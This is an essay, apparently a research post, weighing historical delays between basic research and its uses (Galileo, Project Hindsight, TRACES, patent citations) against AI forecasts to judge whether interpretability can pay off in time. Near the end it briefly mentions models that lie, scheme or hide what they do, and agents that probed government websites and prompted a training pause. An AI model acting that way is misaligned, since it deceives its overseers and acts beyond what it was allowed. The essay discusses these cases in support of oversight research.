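In his comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, Ngo asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical use. Galileo did this more than once. When he presented his telescope to Venice in August 1609, for example, he told the Doge that lookouts could use it to spot enemy ships two hours sooner than with the naked eye.

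Galileo soon had an argument for astronomy as well as for the telescope. In January 1610 he discovered four moons of Jupiter, and within a few years he was offering Spain a way to use them to find longitude, which sailors badly needed. The moons regularly disappear into Jupiter's shadow, and everyone who can see Jupiter sees this at the same moment. A navigator can compare the local time of a disappearance with the time at home, which is listed in a table. Each hour of difference means 15 degrees of longitude.

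Galileo's plan eventually worked on land, but not at sea. Nobody could keep a telescope pointed at Jupiter from a rolling deck, and Galileo's tables weren't accurate enough. Giovanni Cassini published good ones in 1668, 58 years after the discovery, and French surveyors used the method to correct the map of France. Sailors waited another century, then found their longitude with accurate clocks or by measuring the position of our own Moon. Galileo was right that astronomy would help with longitude, but at sea it helped through a different method, and a clockmaker's solution worked about as well. Charbel-Raphaël could cite this as an example of his rule that people can often reach a goal of interpretability by other means.

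Electricity fits Ngo's argument better. Nobody in 1600 could have predicted the electric motor or radio, yet people began to see uses for electricity as soon as they understood a little about it. Benjamin Franklin began studying it around 1746, and by 1750 he had proposed metal rods to protect buildings from lightning. In 1753 an anonymous letter in *The Scots Magazine* described a telegraph with one wire for each letter of the alphabet, more than 80 years before anyone sold a telegraph service.

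Ngo's premise is therefore true of the biggest uses, but researchers with some understanding of a subject could usually name a few smaller ones. Galileo and Franklin could have met Casper's request for a plausible route to practical methods. Interpretability has also moved beyond the stage Ngo described, when nobody knew "what it was or how it worked". If its researchers still couldn't name any plausible use, that would be a worse sign now than in 2020.

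### The sciences nobody cites

People cite microscopy, electricity and astronomy as precedents because they succeeded, but other early research programs failed. Around 1800, phrenologists set out to learn what each part of the brain does. They drew detailed maps of its faculties, read people's character from bumps on the skull, and attracted followers for decades, but the maps were worthless. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid. Able physicists worked on the idea for some twenty years before giving it up. Their work still had an unforeseen use, because a list of possible knots by Thomson's colleague Peter Guthrie Tait helped start a branch of mathematics. In their early years, both groups could have made the same case for patience that interpretability researchers make now.

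Suppose 100 young sciences begin and 5 of them succeed. Someone who looks only at famous successes sees five out of five, and would see 50 out of 50 if 50 had succeeded. The examples look equally encouraging whatever the success rate, so we can learn almost nothing about the rate from them. Estimating it would require a list of young sciences drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

The same selection distorts the waiting times. Sciences that haven't yet found a use don't appear among the successes, which makes the typical wait look too short. But a discovery that went unused for two centuries makes a better story than one that found a use in eight years, so people tell it more often, which makes the typical wait look longer.

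The analogies still rebut the claim that a few years without tools prove a field worthless, but they don't help a funder estimate how likely this field is to succeed, or when.

### Twenty weapon systems

In the 1960s, two parts of the American government tried to measure the contribution of basic research more systematically. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering produced the first study, *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and two naval mines. They compared each system with its predecessor, listed the new technology in it, and traced that technology back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the first work to test it. The teams spent about three months on each system and identified 710 events.

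The results favored research with a purpose. Basic research aimed at a specific assigned problem reached a weapon system about nine years after the idea, while some results of undirected basic research took 20 years or more. About 61% of all events aimed to meet the needs of a particular system, and over 85% of the technological events happened after people working on an application had defined the problem.

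The study doesn't show that pure back-chaining works best, though. Scientific research on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology mattered to many of the systems. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew the design engineers' problems in detail. Stokes would have called much of this use-inspired basic research. In a sample of important scientific contributions, the successful researchers had disagreed with their peers about the best approach, moved away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. This supports Olah's advice to leave room for individual taste, provided that researchers' tastes differ.

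Engineers sometimes began developing a weapon after being assured that all the necessary knowledge existed, when it did not. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and 60% of those for Minuteman II, took place after development had begun. So researchers did a good deal of useful work with the actual system in front of them. AI safety researchers may likewise learn some of what they need only by studying a dangerous model that already exists, which would be a reason to keep people ready to do that.

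The study counted only research done since the Second World War, a large limitation that its preface acknowledges. The engineers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but these were too old to count as events. The final report says it is "hardly likely" that people who didn't know wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could have invented the transistor. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about the value of science as a whole.

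### How the time window changed the answer

An early version of the Hindsight findings said that recent undirected science had contributed very little. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, objected before the Defense Department released the findings, and the department softened the wording. The foundation then commissioned its own study.

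The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). It traced the events behind them as far back as the 1850s and classified each event as nonmission research, which seeks knowledge without regard to its application; mission-oriented research, which serves a particular application; or development. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, and the study concluded that this research "provided the origins" of all five innovations.

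The two kinds of research had very different timing:

| Years before the innovation | Share of nonmission events already complete | Share of mission-oriented events already complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Someone who looked back only 20 years, roughly as far as the Hindsight teams did, would miss 70% of the nonmission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission, and only 21 of those would remain. If the other 30 were spread over time like the mission-oriented events, about 19 of them would remain. If they all fell within the last 20 years, all 30 would remain. The nonmission share would therefore drop from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

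The shorter window thus explains a good part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because 41% is not a very small contribution. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), point to several other differences. The Hindsight teams studied upgrades to existing weapons, while TRACES covered things that were new to the world, which probably depend more on recent science. Each TRACES team also had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as nonmission research. Hindsight gave the invention of the transistor the same weight as any other event, although it mattered far more than most.

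Pirtle and Moore also defend the 20-year window. They argue that if it had cut off much relevant research, we would expect to see more events towards the start of the window, but there were fewer. This is a reasonable point about upgrades to mature weapons, though not about the physics they rely on.

Both sponsors had a stake in the results, since the Defense Department wanted weapons for its money and the National Science Foundation's budget depended on the value of undirected research. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results. That is harsher than the evidence warrants, because TRACES exposed a real limitation of Project Hindsight.

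Both studies also have the selection problem, because they started with technologies that worked and traced them backwards. They can suggest how long successful research took, but not how much research led nowhere.

Whether Hindsight or TRACES is the better guide to interpretability depends on what people want from the field. A probe that monitors a deployed model for one kind of misuse is an improvement to an existing system, like those in Hindsight. A way to rule out deception in every situation would be something new, like the innovations in TRACES, so the long waits in that study are more relevant to it.

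### Patents and papers

In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied the links between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. As Kellogg Insight explains, articles cite the earlier work they rely on, and patents must cite earlier inventions and sometimes cite research. Ahmadpoor and Jones joined these citations into one network and measured the shortest path from each patent to the nearest article. A patent that cites an article directly is one step away, and a patent that only cites such a patent is two steps away.

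Chains of citations linked about 80% of the articles cited at least once to a later patent, and 61% of patents to an earlier article. The chains were typically two to four citations long. Patents that cited an article directly were filed an average of 6.7 years after the article appeared. For articles further from any patent, the average delay rose to almost 20 years.

This design partly avoids the selection problem because it follows research forward from the article as well as backward from the invention, but it still leaves out articles that nobody cited. The 80% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the article, and in such a dense network a path several steps long may mean very little. Many patents never become products, so the delays cover only part of the time it takes to reach something useful.

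Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports a much shorter delay, using figures from the European Research Council. The council looked at 6,671 projects it funded between 2007 and 2016. Patents had cited research from 40% of them, after 3.7 years on average. But the projects were too recent to show a long delay. By 2023, an article from 2015 could have waited at most about eight years for its first patent citation. The Hindsight window had the same limitation, which will shorten the average in any study of recent research.

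| Research | Delay | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by the European Research Council, 2007 to 2016 | 3.7 years on average | Citation in a patent application |
| Articles that patents cite directly | 6.7 years on average | Patent application |
| Directed basic research for weapons | About 9 years | Use in a weapon system |
| Articles further from any patent | Nearly 20 years on average | Patent application |
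| Undirected basic research for weapons | 20 years or more for some events | Use in a weapon system |
| Nonmission research behind five innovations | More than 20 years for 70% of events | The innovation |

The figures measure different things, so they give only a rough range. Basic research done with a practical problem in mind often takes under ten years to produce something useful, while other basic research often takes about twenty. If we count from *Zoom In* in 2020, these delays would end around 2029 and 2040.

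People can disagree about when the wait for interpretability to pay off began. If Sharkey is right that interpretability inherited its ideas from neuroscience, part of that wait has already passed, including the 27 years sparse coding took to reach language models. His history therefore also gives defenders some reason to expect the remaining wait to be shorter.

### Amodei's race

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the pace of interpretability with the pace of AI more explicitly than most of the field's defenders. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted researchers to be able to give a leading model the equivalent of an MRI scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought recent work on circuits had put the field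 on the verge of a major breakthrough.

The essay gives several dates, which don't fit together comfortably:

- Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach the MRI stage within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.
- AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.
- Anthropic has a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

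On the first two dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the earliest date for the AI it was supposed to check, though Amodei wrote only that such AI could arrive that soon, not that it probably would. The third date, the goal for detecting "most model problems", is three years before the start of the period he was willing to bet on for the scan. Either detecting most problems is much easier than the full scan, or he didn't expect Anthropic to meet the goal on current trends. Companies often set goals that ambitious, and missing one would be weak evidence about whether the research works.

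The goal has a date, but the essay doesn't list the problems or say how often a method must find them to count as reliable. Amodei mentions an exercise that could become a test. Teams at Anthropic looked for a fault that colleagues had put into a model, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Researchers could repeat this with many faults, give the tools to only half the teams, and publish how many faults each half found. Without a test like this, people could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether Anthropic met the goal.

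Amodei combines this deadline with a version of the early-science defense. He says interpretability "has the flavor of basic science", which he thinks makes it suitable for academics without large computers. He also argues governments shouldn't yet make companies scan their models, because the practice is so undeveloped that nobody knows what a law should require. He admits there is still a gap between abstract theory and practical value, and he wants much more money and many more people to close it. He thinks each advance makes it easier to find problems in a model, even if the full scan comes late.

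### Two forecasts

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary at least as much as the delays in science. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

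Different definitions explain some of the gap of more than twenty years, but they can't explain most of it. Clark was talking only about AI research, while the panel's definition required AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's company builds such systems, which gives him inside knowledge and also an interest in people believing that the systems are close.

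A rough calculation shows how much the choice of forecast matters. It assumes that interpretability will eventually become useful and that, as before, the chance of this happening is the same in each year until it does. It also assumes that the average wait is nine years for research done with a practical problem in mind and twenty years for research done without one. The chance that interpretability becomes useful before the AI arrives is then 1 − e^(−T/m), where *T* is the number of years left and *m* is the average wait.

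| Years left before advanced AI | Chance of a payoff in time, 9-year average wait | Chance of a payoff in time, 20-year average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (close to Clark's forecast) | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 39% |
| 24 (the panel's median) | 93% | 70% |

The waits come mostly from military hardware of the 1960s, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the comparison between rows is more robust. On the slow forecast, curiosity-driven work has a good chance of arriving in time, and the critics' complaint that it has no practical aim is much less urgent. On the fast forecast, nine tenths of such work would come too late even if all of it were sound. Research aimed at a practical problem is about twice as likely to arrive in time when two years are left, but only about a third more likely when 24 are left. So people who disagree about whether to steer interpretability towards practical tasks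 may be disagreeing about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Speeding up interpretability

Defenders can reply that past delays are a poor guide because AI systems will do much of the research. In the formula, halving the average wait has the same effect as doubling the time left. With two years left, halving the wait would raise the chance that curiosity-driven research pays off in time from 10% to 18%.

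AI already does some interpretability work. Amodei mentions that Anthropic uses models to label features and that his colleagues were trying to automate the search for circuits. Casper had wanted this kind of automation all along. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also covers all of the company's AI research, so it may be a poor measure of automation in interpretability.

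But AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Clark's forecast is early because he expects this speedup. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the average wait for useful results and the time left both halve, so the chance of getting those results in time stays the same. Defenders need AI to speed up interpretability more than capabilities research, and there is some reason to expect the opposite. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training procedure and keep those that improve a benchmark score. Interpretability has no comparable score for an automated researcher to improve. Defenders cite this lack of standards as a reason not to benchmark the field, but it also makes the field harder to automate.

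Some parts of the work have clear measures of success. An automated researcher could look for the smallest circuit that passes strict tests, or for faults that people have deliberately put into a model. If defenders are counting on AI to shorten the wait, they have a strong reason to develop such tests soon. They would also need to address Olah's worry about relying on one AI system to judge whether another can be trusted.

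### Slowing down AI

A slowdown would directly give interpretability more time. In 2025, Amodei hoped that limits on selling advanced chips to China would provide some of that time. He argued that if the United States had a lead of a year or two, it could use part of that lead to make models understandable before building more powerful ones. He thought this much time could decide whether the scan essentially works when it is needed. By the formula, two extra years would help a lot if AI is otherwise two years away, because they would double the time left, but very little if it is 24 years away.

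But Amodei doubted that companies would slow down for safety, even in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He compared holding back the market to stopping a freight train "with your toe". He thought only compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. On that view, the field could gain some of the time it needs by finding clear evidence that a model is scheming.

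By September 2026, Dario Amodei was himself asking for a slower pace of AI development, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't slow development by themselves.

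The first real pauses didn't depend on interpretability. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) links one of them to incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites, a problem people could see from the agents' behavior. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which could take far less time than most basic research. Interpretability could still play a larger role later, particularly if more capable models learn to hide what they are doing.

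### Betting on the slow case

A funder who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive soon can still have reason to support slow research. Suppose the funder sees a 60% chance that it is two years away and a 40% chance that it is twenty years away. Research with an average wait of twenty years has about a 10% chance of paying off in time in the first case and 63% in the second. Multiplying each by the chance of that case gives 6% and 25%, for a total of 31%. About four fifths of that total comes from the case the funder considers less likely.

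This is a respectable argument for curiosity-driven interpretability even if no one predicts a breakthrough by 2028, but defenders who use it have to say that they are mostly preparing for a future in which advanced AI arrives slowly. The same funder would also want to pay for work that helps if it arrives in two years, such as tests of models' behavior and safeguards that don't depend on understanding the model. If advanced AI does arrive that soon, slow research could still be useful afterward, provided people can still study the systems and change them. Their chances of being able to do so depend mainly on the other safeguards, so a defender who expects advanced AI soon has more reason than most to want those safeguards funded.
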